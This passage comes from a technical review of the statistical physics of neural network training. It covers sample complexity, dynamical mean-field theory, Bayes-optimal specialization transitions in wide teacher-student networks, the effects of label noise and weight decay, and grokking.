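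They prove that about $d^{\max(1,\,k^*/2)}$ examples suffice, and that a broad class of efficient algorithms, those built on low-degree polynomials of the data, cannot succeed with fewer. Polynomials and ReLU networks of any depth have $k^*\le2$, so they need a number of examples proportional to $d$. The sign of a product of $r$ Gaussian inputs has $k^*=r$, so it needs about 32,000 examples when $r=3$ and $d=1000$. For targets with $k^*>2$, almost any linear mixing of the relevant inputs lowers $k^*$ to 2 or less.

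The algorithm that achieves these counts computes eigenvectors of a matrix built from pairs of examples, so the counts are not predictions for SGD. They also omit a constant that may grow exponentially with the number of directions.

For $z^3-3z$, the results depend on the training procedure as follows, ignoring logarithmic factors:

| Procedure | Examples needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD, one pass | $d^2$ | Proof |
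| Two steps in a row on each example | $d$ if $\rho$ is of order one | Proof for the correlation loss and weights of length one |
| Alternating SGD, one pass | $d$ if the output learning rate is of order one | Proof with the same simplifications |
| Gradient descent on a fixed batch | Proportional to $d$ | Proof with fixed output weights |
| Plain SGD, many passes | $d$ | Expectation of Arnaboldi and colleagues |
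| Spectral method | $d$ | Proof, but not a training method for networks |

Most people train with many passes of plain SGD, and the theory has the weakest support in this setting. Arnaboldi and colleagues argue that updates on other examples between two visits to the same example should not erase the effect of its label on the weights, as long as the examples are only weakly correlated. This is plausible, but they have not proved it.

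### Memorization

The label's trace in the activation is also the start of memorization. For example, a linear student could start at zero and train on 1000 examples with $d=1000$ input dimensions and labels that are pure noise of variance one. After one full-batch step of size $0.5/d$, each example has moved its own prediction halfway to its label, and the other 999 examples have added random noise of variance 0.25 to that prediction. The mean squared training error falls from 1 to $0.25+0.25=0.5$ even though there is nothing to learn. A test prediction receives only the noise, so the test error rises to 1.25.

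Reusing training data breaks the overlap equations because the next gradient depends on the activations on training examples, which now contain functions of the labels and are no longer Gaussian. With Gaussian inputs, the activations on test examples remain Gaussian, so the overlaps still determine the test error.

### Dynamical mean-field theory

The tool that physicists use for repeated passes is dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT). It replaces the many coupled training examples by a single representative one and follows its activation through time:

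$$s(t)=u(t)+\sum_{t'<t}R(t,t')\,G(t') .$$

Here $G(t')$ is the push that the example gave the weights at step $t'$, and the response $R(t,t')$ measures how much of that push remains at step $t$. The term $u(t)$ is Gaussian noise whose covariance between two times is the overlap of the weights at those times. In the two-step algorithm the sum has one term, $\rho\,y\,g'(s)$. In one-pass training the sum is empty, which recovers the classical theory. The covariance and the response are averages over the process, so theorists have to solve for all of them together. The overlaps at one moment no longer determine those at the next, so the equations have to include the whole history of training.

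Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, used DMFT to follow a network with $m$ hidden units that learns noisy labels from a fixed dataset. Their time variable equals the number of passes times the learning rate, if each example moves the weights by a step of size $\eta/d$. With small initial output weights, training had three stages:

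- At times of order one, the network learned the target's direction, and training and test error fell together.
- At times between one and $m$, the training error fell slowly while the test error hardly changed.
- At times of order $m$, the training error went to zero and the test error rose, because the network lost the direction it had learned.

Wider networks overfit later when the number of examples per weight stays the same. If the output weights instead start large, of order $\sqrt m$, training and test error fall together only at times of order $1/m$, until the network has learned the best linear fit. At times of order one, the test error stays at that level while the hidden weights move in irrelevant directions to fit the training labels. SGD runs with 200 inputs followed the calculated curves closely.

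The calculation has serious gaps as an account of specialization. Its target has one direction and a linear part, so training involves neither a long search for that direction nor a symmetric plateau. Its starting conditions also keep the hidden units' overlaps with the target equal to one another throughout training. Montanari and Urbani note that targets with two or more directions would require training times that grow with $\log d$, whereas DMFT takes $d$ to infinity at a fixed time. They also approximate the error on each example by a Gaussian random function and use gradient flow instead of finite steps.

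Reusing data also allows training time to increase without adding examples. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) derives the threshold number of examples per input dimension that gradient descent needs to learn the relevant directions in a class of two-layer networks. The threshold coincides with a change in the eigenvalues of the loss's matrix of second derivatives after an early phase of training. Below such a threshold, training for more epochs does not make up for having too few examples.

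### Comparing epochs with samples

If a plateau ends within the first epoch, the number of examples processed is directly comparable to the one-pass prediction, apart from any duplicates in the dataset. After the first epoch, the number of epochs times the dataset size counts gradient evaluations, most of which reuse earlier examples.

Suppose a network with 1000 inputs trains on 20,000 examples of $z^3-3z$. The one-pass estimate of a million examples would be 50 epochs. A drop in the third epoch, after at most 60,000 evaluations, does not show that the information exponent is below 3, because reusing examples may have made the lower generative exponent the relevant one. A drop in the fiftieth epoch would match the estimate numerically but would not confirm it, because the estimate assumes a million fresh examples and the network has trained on only 20,000.

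The symmetric plateau is a better candidate for conversion when the dataset is large. The two-unit soft committee machine with 1000 inputs needs about $39/\eta$ examples per input to escape, which is about $1/\eta$ passes through a dataset with 40 examples per input. Each example shifts its own activation by roughly $0.1\eta$ per pass on the plateau, so the total shift is about 0.1, well below the typical activation of 0.6. With four examples per input, the total shift would be about 1 if the error on each example stayed the same. The student would then probably start to fit individual examples before its units separated, making the one-pass prediction unusable.

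A small gap between training and test error at the time of the drop supports using the one-pass prediction for a symmetric plateau. It is weaker support for using the prediction for a search, because at $\rho=0.1$ reuse shifts each activation only slightly but already makes the search for $z^3-3z$ ten times shorter. Where new data are available, a better check is to repeat the run with fresh examples throughout, keeping the number of steps and the learning rate the same. If the drop comes later with fresh data, reuse had shortened the plateau. If it comes earlier, fitting individual examples had prolonged it.

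## Networks with many hidden units

The soft committee machine has only a few hidden units, however many inputs it has, but layers in practical networks are often about as wide as their input. Theorists model such layers with extensive width, where the number of hidden units $k$ grows in proportion to the input dimension $d$. Calculations for this case became possible only recently, and they mostly describe what a perfect learner could learn from a training set, not how training proceeds. They also predict specialization, but simulations suggest that a wide network can stay in the unspecialized state for much longer than a narrow one.

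### Why a few overlaps no longer suffice

The error of a two-unit student depends on only seven overlaps. With 1000 inputs and 500 units in both student and teacher, there are 250,000 student-teacher overlaps and 125,250 student-student ones, so the overlaps are hardly a simpler description than the student's 500,000 weights.

The symmetric plateau also becomes hard to detect. In Saad and Solla's solution, the cosine between a student unit on the plateau and any teacher unit is $R/\sqrt Q=1/\sqrt K$, while two unrelated vectors in $d$ dimensions have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$. For $d=1000$, this chance value is 0.032. The plateau cosine is 0.71 with two hidden units but 0.045 with 500, which is too close to chance for a single overlap to show whether a unit has learned the shared role.

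Networks with many hidden units also need more data. With a few hidden units, specialization needs a number of examples proportional to $d$, for instance about $2.04\,d$ for the two-unit network in *The committee machine* (2018). A two-layer network whose number of hidden units is proportional to $d$ has on the order of $d^2$ weights. *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023) found that with a number of examples proportional to $d$, fitting a linear readout to fixed features is optimal for a wide random teacher. Training the hidden units gives an advantage only with about $d^2$ examples.

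### The universal phase and the specialized phase

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, calculated the best possible error in this regime. Their teacher is

$$y=\frac1{\sqrt k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_i\,\sigma\Big(\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\Big)+\text{noise of variance }\Delta,$$

with random weights $w_i$ and Gaussian inputs. The readout weight $v_i$ sets how strongly unit $i$ affects the output. The student has the same architecture and averages the predictions of all weight settings, each in proportion to its probability given the data. No other learner has a lower average error, so the student's error is called Bayes-optimal.

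The number of training examples limits which parts of the target such a student can learn. The linear part depends on $d$ numbers, the quadratic part on a symmetric matrix with about $d^2/2$ entries, and the cubic part on about $d^3/6$ entries. For $d=200$, the counts are 200, 20,100 and 1,353,400. With 100,000 examples, the student can learn the linear part almost exactly and the quadratic part to some extent, but it cannot learn the cubic entries one by one. To get the cubic and higher parts right, it has to find the teacher's weight vectors, which contain 20,000 numbers when $k=100$ and determine the whole target.

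A similar count reduces the overlaps to a manageable set. An overlap between units that do not correspond is about $1/\sqrt d$. The squares of all these overlaps, summed and divided by $k$, come to about $k/d$, which does not vanish in a large network. The sum of their cubes is at most about $k/d^{3/2}$, which does. The quadratic part therefore needs a collective overlap $R_2$ between the student's matrix and the teacher's. The higher orders depend only on $Q(v)$, the overlap between a student unit and its counterpart in the teacher with readout $v$. The error is

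$$\epsilon=c_2^2\,(R_{\max}-R_2)+\big\langle v^2\,[\,g(1)-g(Q(v))\,]\big\rangle_v,\qquad g(q)=\sum_{\ell\ge3}c_\ell^2\,q^\ell,$$

where $c_\ell$ is the activation's Hermite coefficient of order $\ell$ and $R_{\max}$ is the value of $R_2$ for a perfect student.

Below a critical sample ratio, $Q(v)=0$ for every $v$. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase, because the error is the same whether the teacher's weights are Gaussian or $\pm 1$. Above the critical ratio, student units align with teacher units, and the error starts to depend on the distribution of the weights.

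For $\sigma(x)=\tanh(2x)$, which has no quadratic part, the error in the universal phase does not depend on the amount of data. The student has learned the linear part, and the rest contributes 0.103 to the teacher's output variance of 0.635. With ReLU units, the error declines gradually with more data because the student also learns some of the quadratic part.

If all readouts are equal, the weights are Gaussian and $c_2=0$, the theory reduces to finding the overlap $q$ that maximizes

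$$\Phi(q)=-\frac{\alpha}{2}\ln\big(\Delta+g(1)-g(q)\big)+\frac12\big[\,q+\ln(1-q)\,\big],$$

where $\alpha=n/(kd)$ is the number of examples per weight. The first term rewards a good fit, and the second reflects how few weight settings have a large overlap. For $\tanh(2x)$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the maximum jumps from $q=0$ to $q\approx0.83$ at about 3.5 examples per weight, and the error falls from 0.103 to 0.055. If the network is half as wide as its input, this takes about $1.76\,d^2$ examples, or 70,000 for $d=200$.

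The formula also shows why the unspecialized state is hard to leave. Near $q=0$, $g(q)$ grows only as $q^3$, while the bracket falls as $q^2/2$, so $q=0$ is a local maximum at every sample ratio. More data make the specialized state better but do not make the unspecialized one unstable. Biehl and colleagues found a similar pattern for wide students in their high-temperature theory.

### Readout weights decide which units specialize first

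A teacher unit with a large readout affects the labels more, so the student can find it with fewer examples. Barbier and colleagues tested readouts that take the values $\pm3/\sqrt5$ and $\pm1/\sqrt5$ equally often. For $\tanh(2x)$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the formula predicts that the student specializes to the teacher units with larger readouts at about two examples per weight, earlier than with equal readouts, and to the other half at about ten. That weaker half accounts for only a tenth of the error in the universal phase, so the error falls only slightly at the second transition. With a continuous distribution of readouts, the theory predicts an infinite sequence of transitions.

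Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, derived a threshold for each unit separately. With the readout vector scaled to length one, and for activations without a quadratic part, teacher unit $i$ can be learned only if

$$\frac nd\,\frac{v_i^2}{\Delta+\epsilon}>\lambda_\sigma .$$

Units that the student has not yet learned act as extra noise through $\epsilon$. The constant $\lambda_\sigma$ is the smallest $\lambda$ for which $\lambda g(q)+q+\ln(1-q)$ reaches zero at some $q>0$. For $\tanh(2x)$, $\lambda_\sigma$ is about 19. When a unit crosses the threshold, its overlap jumps.

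If the readouts are dense, meaning all of similar size, then $v_i^2\approx1/k$ and learning starts only when the number of examples $n$ is proportional to $kd$. If instead $v_i\propto i^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1/2$, the strongest units contribute a fixed share of the output at any network width, so the student can learn them with far fewer examples. The number of learnable units grows as $(n/d)^{1/(2\beta)}$ until all $k$ are learnable at around $k^{2\beta}d$ examples.

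The table shows what this means when $k$ grows in proportion to $d$ and the number of examples grows in proportion to $d^2$, which keeps the sample ratio fixed.

| Readouts | Learnable units | Share of all units | Best possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, above threshold | $\propto d$ | Constant | Constant |
| Power law, $\beta=1/2$ | $\propto d/\ln d$ | $\propto 1/\ln d$ | $\propto \ln\ln d/\ln d$ |
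| Power law, $\beta=1$ | $\propto\sqrt d$ | $\propto1/\sqrt d$ | $\propto1/\sqrt d$ |
| Exponential decay | $\propto\ln d$ | $\propto\ln d/d$ | $\propto\ln d/d$ |

One finite example is a network of $\tanh(2x)$ units with $d=200$, $k=100$, $\beta=1$ and $\Delta=0.01$. By the threshold formula, two examples per weight are enough to learn about 21 of the 100 units, and the weakest takes about 32 per weight. Each unit is learned abruptly, but the total error follows a smooth power law in $n$, apart from small steps. A wide network can therefore specialize throughout without a visible jump in its error.

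### Why purely quadratic units do not specialize

*Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024) derived a closed-form expression for the best possible error when $\sigma(x)=x^2$. As in the second-order part of Ren and Lee's targets, the teacher's directions can rotate without changing the function, so a student can match the function without finding any teacher unit. If the teacher's weights are Gaussian, all the rotated versions are equally probable, and they remain so however much data the student sees.

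If each weight must be $+1$ or $-1$, almost every rotation gives some weights other values. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) therefore predict that quadratic units do specialize in that case, in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*.

### What supports the theory

Very little of this is proved. Barbier and colleagues show that the best possible error is the same whether the student is given the readouts or learns them. They also partially prove the main formula for a special activation. The rest relies on the replica method and on the assumption that, on a fresh input, the outputs of the teacher and of students drawn from the posterior (the distribution of weight settings given the data) are jointly Gaussian. A direct test of this assumption with 300 inputs, 150 ReLU units and six examples per weight agreed well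 with the prediction.

For networks with one hidden layer, the theory is conjectured to be exact if the activation has no quadratic part. The conjecture does not cover ReLU, and results for quadratic units give a reason to doubt that the theory is exact there. A rigorous result for quadratic units with Gaussian weights agrees with the unspecialized solution, but when $k$ is smaller than about $d$, the theory's equations seem to select a specialized one. The two solutions differ by at most about 1% in the quantity that the theory maximizes, so numerical error may explain the disagreement.

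Nguyen and Barbier avoid replicas by treating each unit in turn as the only unknown and the uncertainty about the others as Gaussian noise. This argument is also heuristic, but it gives the same equations for dense readouts.

The simulations mostly used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for sampling weights from the posterior. Barbier and colleagues started it at the teacher's weights in networks with 200 inputs, and it reproduced the predicted errors and overlaps. The predictions also held for MNIST images reduced to 12 by 12 pixels and labelled by a random teacher, except when there were few examples. These runs confirm that the specialized state exists and has the predicted error, but they do not show that a randomly initialized network can find it. Nguyen and Barbier started the predicted learnable units at the teacher's weights and the others at random, so their simulations do not test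 the predicted number of learnable units.

### What training reaches

From a random start, both the sampler and the Adam optimizer, a common variant of gradient descent, behaved very differently. With equal or four-valued readouts, the sampler quickly reached the error of the universal phase and stayed there, even though the specialized state was better. The number of steps it needed to escape grew exponentially with $d$. For the same kind of teacher with $\pm1$ weights, another sampler specialized only if it started near the teacher. With Gaussian readouts, the tests were inconclusive about whether specialization is hard to reach.

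Adam showed the same plateau at ten examples per weight. It stalled close to the error of the universal phase with $\tanh(2x)$ units, and at twice that error with ReLU units. The error doubles because Adam ends with one set of weights, whereas the best predictor averages over many. In the theory, averaging over $s$ sampled sets of weights gives an error $(s+1)/s$ times the optimum. A ReLU student with 500 units, trained on a teacher with 100, reached the error of a five-sample average, so the extra units helped it approach the universal error but not specialize.

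Barbier and colleagues conjecture that, for such targets, no algorithm can get below the universal error in time polynomial in $d$. Nguyen and Barbier's formula offers a plausible reason. The log-probability that a single unit has overlap $q$ with its teacher unit is $d$ times a function that first falls as $q$ rises from zero. A unit therefore has to pass through settings that are exponentially unlikely in $d$ before more overlap starts to raise the probability.

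This plateau lengthens exponentially with $d$, whereas the one in the soft committee machine lengthens only with the logarithm of $d$. An experimenter can test for it by training networks of several sizes at a fixed sample ratio and width ratio. If each additional 50 inputs multiplies the number of updates before the drop by the same factor, the networks were probably trapped in the unspecialized state. Large networks would then not reach the drop in any realistic training time.

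Gradient training does better when the readouts vary widely. Nguyen and Barbier trained students with Adam on a power-law teacher with $\beta=1$. When a student's width was close to the predicted number of learnable units, its error followed the optimal scaling with data. Even with a lot of data, about the weakest 5% of features remained unlearned. Nguyen and Barbier could not tell whether this was due to a higher threshold for Adam or to their training settings. The strong features may be easier to find because, with about $d^2$ examples, the left-hand side of the threshold condition grows with $d$ for the strongest unit but stays constant when the readouts are equal.

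### Two hidden layers

In networks with two hidden layers, the first layer generally specializes before the second. In the equations of Barbier and colleagues, the second layer can overlap with the teacher's only if the first layer already does. With $\tanh$ units, $\Delta=0.2$ and layers half as wide as the input, the second layer specialized at around $2.8\,d^2$ examples, or 3.7 per weight. The transition was smooth when the readout weights were Gaussian and abrupt when they were equal.

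Even when the readouts are equal, first-layer units differ in importance because the random second-layer weights determine how much each one affects the output. This probably explains why the sampler, started at random, found a state in which the first layer had specialized and the second had not. Adam did not reach this state, and its error stalled at the level of a fully unspecialized network. For activations with neither a linear nor a quadratic part, the theory predicts that all layers specialize at the same sample ratio, regardless of depth.

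Nguyen and Barbier extended the two-layer formula to power-law and other uneven readouts. With widths $k_1$ and $k_2$, the student learns nothing until the number of examples $n$ is of order $k_1d$, when it abruptly starts to learn the first layer and the strongest second-layer units together. Even a strong second-layer feature cannot be learned earlier, as it can in a one-layer network, because it takes its inputs from the whole first layer. The number of second-layer units learned follows the one-layer rule with $d$ replaced by $k_1$. When $n$ is far above $k_1d$, the error falls as $k_1d/n$ for every choice of readouts.

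### Whether one student unit still matches one teacher unit

The theory of wide networks assumes that student and teacher units match one-to-one. Barbier and colleagues argue that a student unit cannot align with more than one teacher unit because the student has the same width and weight distribution as the teacher. Their simulations of the specialized state started at the teacher's weights, where the units are already matched, so they could not show whether a student trained from scratch would divide the features differently. A student with 500 units cannot match a teacher with 100 one-to-one, and the theory does not cover a specialized state for that case.

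A network can also specialize without all of its hidden units matching the teacher's. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, count a network as specialized if a fixed share of its units align with the teacher's. Units with weak readouts can still align no better than chance.

On the symmetric plateau of a small network, all hidden units share one role. In the universal phase of a wide network, the units of a typical student differ from one another, and none resembles a particular teacher unit. Together they approximate the quadratic part of the target, and many rotated sets of weights do so equally well. Specialization therefore breaks a symmetry that is closer to a rotation than to an exchange of units. High similarity between units before the drop in error is no longer a reliable test for specialization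 in a wide network. A better test is to count the units whose largest overlap with a feature of the task rises clearly above chance.

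## Noisy labels and targets the network cannot match

In the solved models, the target is realizable, meaning that some setting of the student's weights reproduces every label exactly. Real labels contain errors, and they may not come from a function the student can represent. Some departures from realizability only raise the final error, while others prevent specialization altogether.

### Label noise

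Saad and Solla, in *Learning with Noise and Regularizers in Multilayer Neural Networks*, added Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the teacher's output and kept the rest of the online model unchanged. With fresh examples the noise averages out of the mean gradient, so training still goes through a symmetric plateau and then specialization. But each noisy label moves the weights a little in a random direction, and the student never settles exactly on the teacher. For small noise and a small learning rate $\eta$, the error against the noiseless teacher ends at

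$$\epsilon_g\approx\frac{\sqrt3}{6\pi}\,\eta\,\sigma^2K\approx0.092\,\eta\,\sigma^2K .$$

For two hidden units, $\eta=0.1$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$, this is 0.0018, compared with a noiseless plateau at 0.0116. The drop is still large, but it is hard to see in practice because noisy test labels add $\sigma^2/2=0.05$ to the test loss throughout training. The measured loss therefore falls only from about 0.062 to 0.052.

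The residual error is proportional to the learning rate, so a decaying learning rate removes it. A small learning rate also lengthens the plateau, so Saad and Solla suggest keeping the rate high until the units have specialized and then lowering it. In their numerical solutions for three hidden units, the error fell fastest when the rate decayed as the inverse square root of time.

A little noise shortens the plateau because it increases the differences between student units. The escape rate rises in proportion to $\eta\sigma^2$ when the noise is small, but falls when the noise is larger, so the units stay alike for longer.

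Noise inside the teacher's hidden units is more harmful than noise on its output. It passes through the nonlinear activation and changes the average label, so the student learns a slightly different function, and decaying the learning rate does not remove the resulting error. In the numerical solutions, this kind of noise did not change the length of the plateau.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and practitioners often use it to counter noise, but in the online model it can prevent specialization. Saad and Rattray, in *Learning with Regularizers in Multi-layer Neural Networks*, subtracted $(\gamma/N)J_i$ from each student vector $J_i$ at every step. The student leaves the plateau only if a small difference between its units grows. Above a critical $\gamma$, weight decay shrinks this difference faster than the saddle amplifies it, and the student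 stays on the plateau forever.

For three hidden units and $\eta=0.2$, the critical value of $\gamma$ is 0.006. Consistent with this value, the student in the full equations escaped at $\gamma=0.005$ but not at 0.007. Even when it escaped, the error fell by only a sixth, from 0.0203 on the plateau to a final 0.0169, because the decay also keeps the specialized vectors too short. For wide students the critical value is about $\eta/(\pi^2K)$, or 0.0002 for 100 units at the same learning rate.

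A fixed weight decay never helped in their calculations, with or without label noise. A decay that varied over time shortened the plateau at learning rates near the optimum, provided the decay fell to zero once the units had specialized.

### One student unit and two teacher units

A student with fewer units than the teacher could copy the strongest teacher units and ignore the rest, or use one unit to approximate several. The smallest case has one student unit with output weight $a$ and two orthogonal teacher units of equal strength.

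| Student unit | Weight vector | $a$ | Error | Stationary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies one teacher unit | $B_1$ | 1 | 0.167 | No |
| Averages both, $a$ fixed | $B_1+B_2$ | 1 | 0.030 | Yes |
| Averages both, $a$ trainable | $0.408\,(B_1+B_2)$ | 2 | 0.0116 | Yes |

The copy is not a stable state, because the missing teacher unit leaves an error that correlates with $B_2$ and pulls the student towards $B_2$. *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the average in the last row is the only nontrivial stationary state, apart from the same state with both signs flipped. Each unit of a two-unit student also occupies this state on the symmetric plateau. The single unit therefore ends training in a state that the two-unit student later leaves, and its loss curve has no second drop.

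If the teacher units differ in strength, the single student unit overlaps more with the stronger one but still overlaps with the weaker one. By the same stationarity condition, if one teacher unit is three times as strong as the other, the student's overlap with it is a little over three times as large. This imbalance changes smoothly with the strengths.

### Students with several units, but too few

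For erf units and a teacher with $M$ orthogonal, equally strong units, Şimşek and colleagues found stationary states that combine copying and averaging. In the best of these, $K-1$ of the $K$ student units each copy one teacher unit, and the last averages the remaining $M-K+1$. The error then equals that of a single student unit fitting $M-K+1$ teacher units.

When a student with two units and trainable output weights learns from a teacher with three units, both student units point along the sum of the teacher vectors on the plateau, and the error is 0.0203. After the escape, one student unit copies a teacher unit and the other averages the remaining two, and the error falls to 0.0116. The transition still occurs, but it removes 43% of the plateau error instead of all of it. The averaging unit stays in a plateau-like state permanently, so a few units with evenly spread overlaps at the end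 of training do not show that specialization failed.

Whether training reaches this arrangement depends on the student's relative width. In simulations that followed the exact average gradient from 20 random starts per setting:

- With fewer than about 46% as many units as the teacher, every run ended in the copy-and-average state.
- With more than about 60%, every run ended with each student unit approximately copying a different teacher unit.
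- Between these widths, the result depended on the random start.

The approximate copies have the lower error only above about 75%, so between 60% and 75% training always ended in the arrangement with the higher error. The units of ReLU students divided the work in a similar way, but none was an exact copy.

### Students with too many units

A student with more units than the teacher can match it perfectly. Richert and colleagues scaled the outputs so that every unit takes part. With four student units and two teacher units, two student units specialized to each teacher unit. The plateau's length grew in proportion to $K$ because the scaling divides the effective learning rate by $K$.

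After the drop, the error fell as $1/t^2$ instead of exponentially. If one of the two copies is slightly too long and the other slightly too short, their errors cancel to first order, so training barely pushes them back to equal lengths. Redundancy also helps against label noise, as the residual error fell roughly as $1/K$ in these students, whereas it grows in proportion to $K$ in Saad and Solla's matched networks with unscaled outputs.

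### A different activation function

The Hermite expansion covers the case where student and teacher have different activations, because a student unit and a teacher unit interact only through the orders that both activations contain. If the teacher units are orthogonal and equally strong, as in Ren and Lee's targets, orders one and two cannot separate them, so specialization needs a shared order of three or more. Oostwal and colleagues' comparison of ReLU with sigmoidal networks does not cover mismatched activations, because they gave student and teacher the same one.

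The erf function has only odd-order terms. A ReLU equals $y/2+|y|/2$, so its only odd-order term is the linear one, and this is the only term the two functions share. An erf student without bias terms that learns from two ReLU teacher units can therefore fit only $\tfrac12(B_1+B_2)\cdot\xi$. Replacing $B_1$ and $B_2$ with any other pair of orthogonal unit vectors with the same sum would leave its loss unchanged, so its units cannot align with separate teacher units, however long it trains. With unit-length teacher vectors, its error cannot fall below 0.41, compared with 0.66 for a student that always outputs zero. A ReLU student with an erf teacher also fails to specialize.

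Bias terms would change this, because a shifted erf unit also has even-order components. A milder mismatch, such as that between tanh and erf, should preserve the transition and add only a small final error, since both functions have a third-order component.

### Units that memorize without specializing

In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025) calculated the equilibrium states of students that have many hidden units but far more inputs and are trained on a finite dataset. The student has the teacher's architecture and output weights, and weight decay limits the length of its weight vectors. The paper reports the overlap between student units and their teacher counterparts, and the overlap between corresponding units of two students sampled independently for the same training data.

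| State | Overlap with own teacher unit | Overlap between the two students |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | At the common level | At the common level |
| Memorizing | At the common level | Above it |
| Specialized | Above it | Above it |

In the memorizing state, the units have taken on distinct roles, but the particular training examples determine those roles. The permutation symmetry is broken, yet the network generalizes poorly. An earlier replica calculation by Ahr and colleagues contains a similar state, in which unspecialized students at low temperature, given enough examples, began to agree with one another although none aligned with one teacher unit more than another.

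The temperature determines which state the student leaves when it specializes. At moderate temperature, it leaves the symmetric state, abruptly with erf units and continuously with ReLU units, as in the high-temperature theory. Close to zero temperature, which corresponds to minimizing the training loss, the equilibrium before the transition is the memorizing state, and the transition is abrupt for both activations. This conflicts with the continuous ReLU transition that Afanah and Rosenow derived for all temperatures. The results may differ because leaving the memorizing state is a different transition from leaving the symmetric state.

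Pérez Ortiz and colleagues compared the theory with full-batch gradient descent in networks with 500 inputs and 10 hidden units. From random starting weights and with little data, gradient descent reached the error the theory gives for the memorizing state. Gradient descent reached the specialized state only at about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU and 2.5 for erf. The best possible learner, by comparison, needs one example per weight to reach zero error on noiseless labels.

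Weight decay is useful here, unlike in the online model with fixed decay. With little data, strong decay keeps the student in the symmetric state, which generalizes better than the memorizing one. With more data, the decay must be much weaker for the units to specialize, but if it is too weak, the student can get trapped in the memorizing state. The best decay strength therefore drops abruptly as the dataset grows. A training run that changes abruptly after a small adjustment to weight decay may have crossed a boundary between two of these states.

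If units memorize training examples, two of the measurements described earlier would be misleading. The symmetry-breaking distance would be large, and units could match across random seeds because all the seeds were trained on the same data. Training each seed on a different sample should distinguish these units from ones that copy features of the task, because only the latter would still match.

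### Targets without a finite teacher

Most real targets are probably not the output of any small network. The symmetric state still exists for such targets, because copying a unit of a narrower network produces a stationary point whatever the labels are. The width test therefore remains valid.

How much the student's error falls when it leaves that state depends on the target. With $M$ equally strong teacher units, the plateau error is about $0.0075M$ for large $M$, and each student unit that specializes removes about 0.0075. A two-unit student facing 100 teacher units lowers its error by only 1% when its units separate. A much wider student would gain more, but in stages if the parts of the target differ in strength. In *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks with Finite Width and Input Dimension*, Tian found, without assuming Gaussian inputs, that student units in ReLU networks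 specialize first to the teacher units with large outgoing weights. Many stages of decreasing size can merge into a smooth loss curve, as they do in wide networks with power-law readouts.

Individual units can thus still change roles abruptly when the network cannot match the target, but the total error drops sharply only if many units change at about the same time or if a few of them account for much of the remaining error.

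## Judging grokking as a specialization transition

In grokking, a network suddenly improves on unseen data after it has already fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (two layers, four attention heads and about 400,000 parameters) to fill in the tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. The networks saw a random share of each table and had to predict the missing entries. Every number was an abstract symbol, so a network could learn about it only from the equations that contained it. One network trained on half of the division table reached close to perfect training accuracy in under 1000 steps, but its accuracy on the missing entries barely improved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up.

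Addition behaves the same way. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) used full-batch gradient descent to train a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97. The network fitted the training entries within a million steps, while its test accuracy stayed near chance. After about ten times as many steps, test accuracy jumped to 100%.

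The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues studied a table that composes permutations of five objects. When they trained on 25–30% of its entries, each percentage point removed from the training set raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would multiply the time by five to eight. With larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rose more closely together.

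### Why the one-pass theory cannot produce the delay

Training and test error don't differ in one-pass training, so a specialization account of grokking must use finite data. Based on the equilibrium calculations of Pérez Ortiz and colleagues, grokking could be the transition from a memorizing state, in which the training examples determine the units' roles, to the specialized state.

In the finite-data version of the theory, the hidden units already differ before the jump, so finding dissimilar units then would be evidence against a symmetric plateau but not against this kind of specialization. The better test is whether the units start to align with features of the task.

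### A first-order transition in the hidden units

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, come closest to the theory of committee machines. They study networks with one hidden layer that train with weight decay and noise until they reach equilibrium. One of their two teachers depends on a single direction $w^*$ of a Gaussian input,

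$$y=z+\epsilon\,(z^3-3z),\qquad z=w^*\cdot x,$$

and the student has erf units. The other task is addition modulo a prime $P$, with units that square their input.

For wide networks, the calculation treats the hidden units as independent draws from one probability distribution. In the cubic model, the distribution depends on the overlap $\Phi=w\cdot w^*$ between a unit and the teacher's direction. When the input dimension $d$ is large, nearly all units sit where this distribution has its highest peaks. The number and position of the peaks depend on

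$$u=\frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4\,d\,N},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $N$ the number of hidden units, $\sigma^2$ the noise and $\sigma_a^2$ the scale of the output weights. For small $u$ the only peak is at $\Phi=0$. At a critical value, about 30.2 for $\epsilon=-0.3$, peaks near $\Phi=\pm1$ become equally high. Some units now align with the teacher while others do not, much as droplets coexist with vapour. With still more data, all units align.

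Rubin and colleagues tested this on 200 networks, each with 700 hidden units and 150 inputs, trained on 3000 examples. The networks began to learn the cubic part of the target when the noise fell to about 0.18. With these settings, the formula gives $u=30.2$. A network whose hidden features stayed as they were at initialization would need about 500,000 examples to learn that part.

This is good evidence for an abrupt change in the hidden units, but it does not fully explain grokking:

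- The transition occurs as the data, noise or width changes, and the theory describes only equilibrium. It contains no prediction about the length of a delay.
- The calculation replaces the sum over training examples with an average over all inputs, which removes the gap between training and test error. In the modular-addition model, the training set is the entire table. Rubin and colleagues recovered the gap by simulation, with 600 examples and seven million epochs. Networks with 700 hidden units showed a long flat test loss and then a sharp drop.
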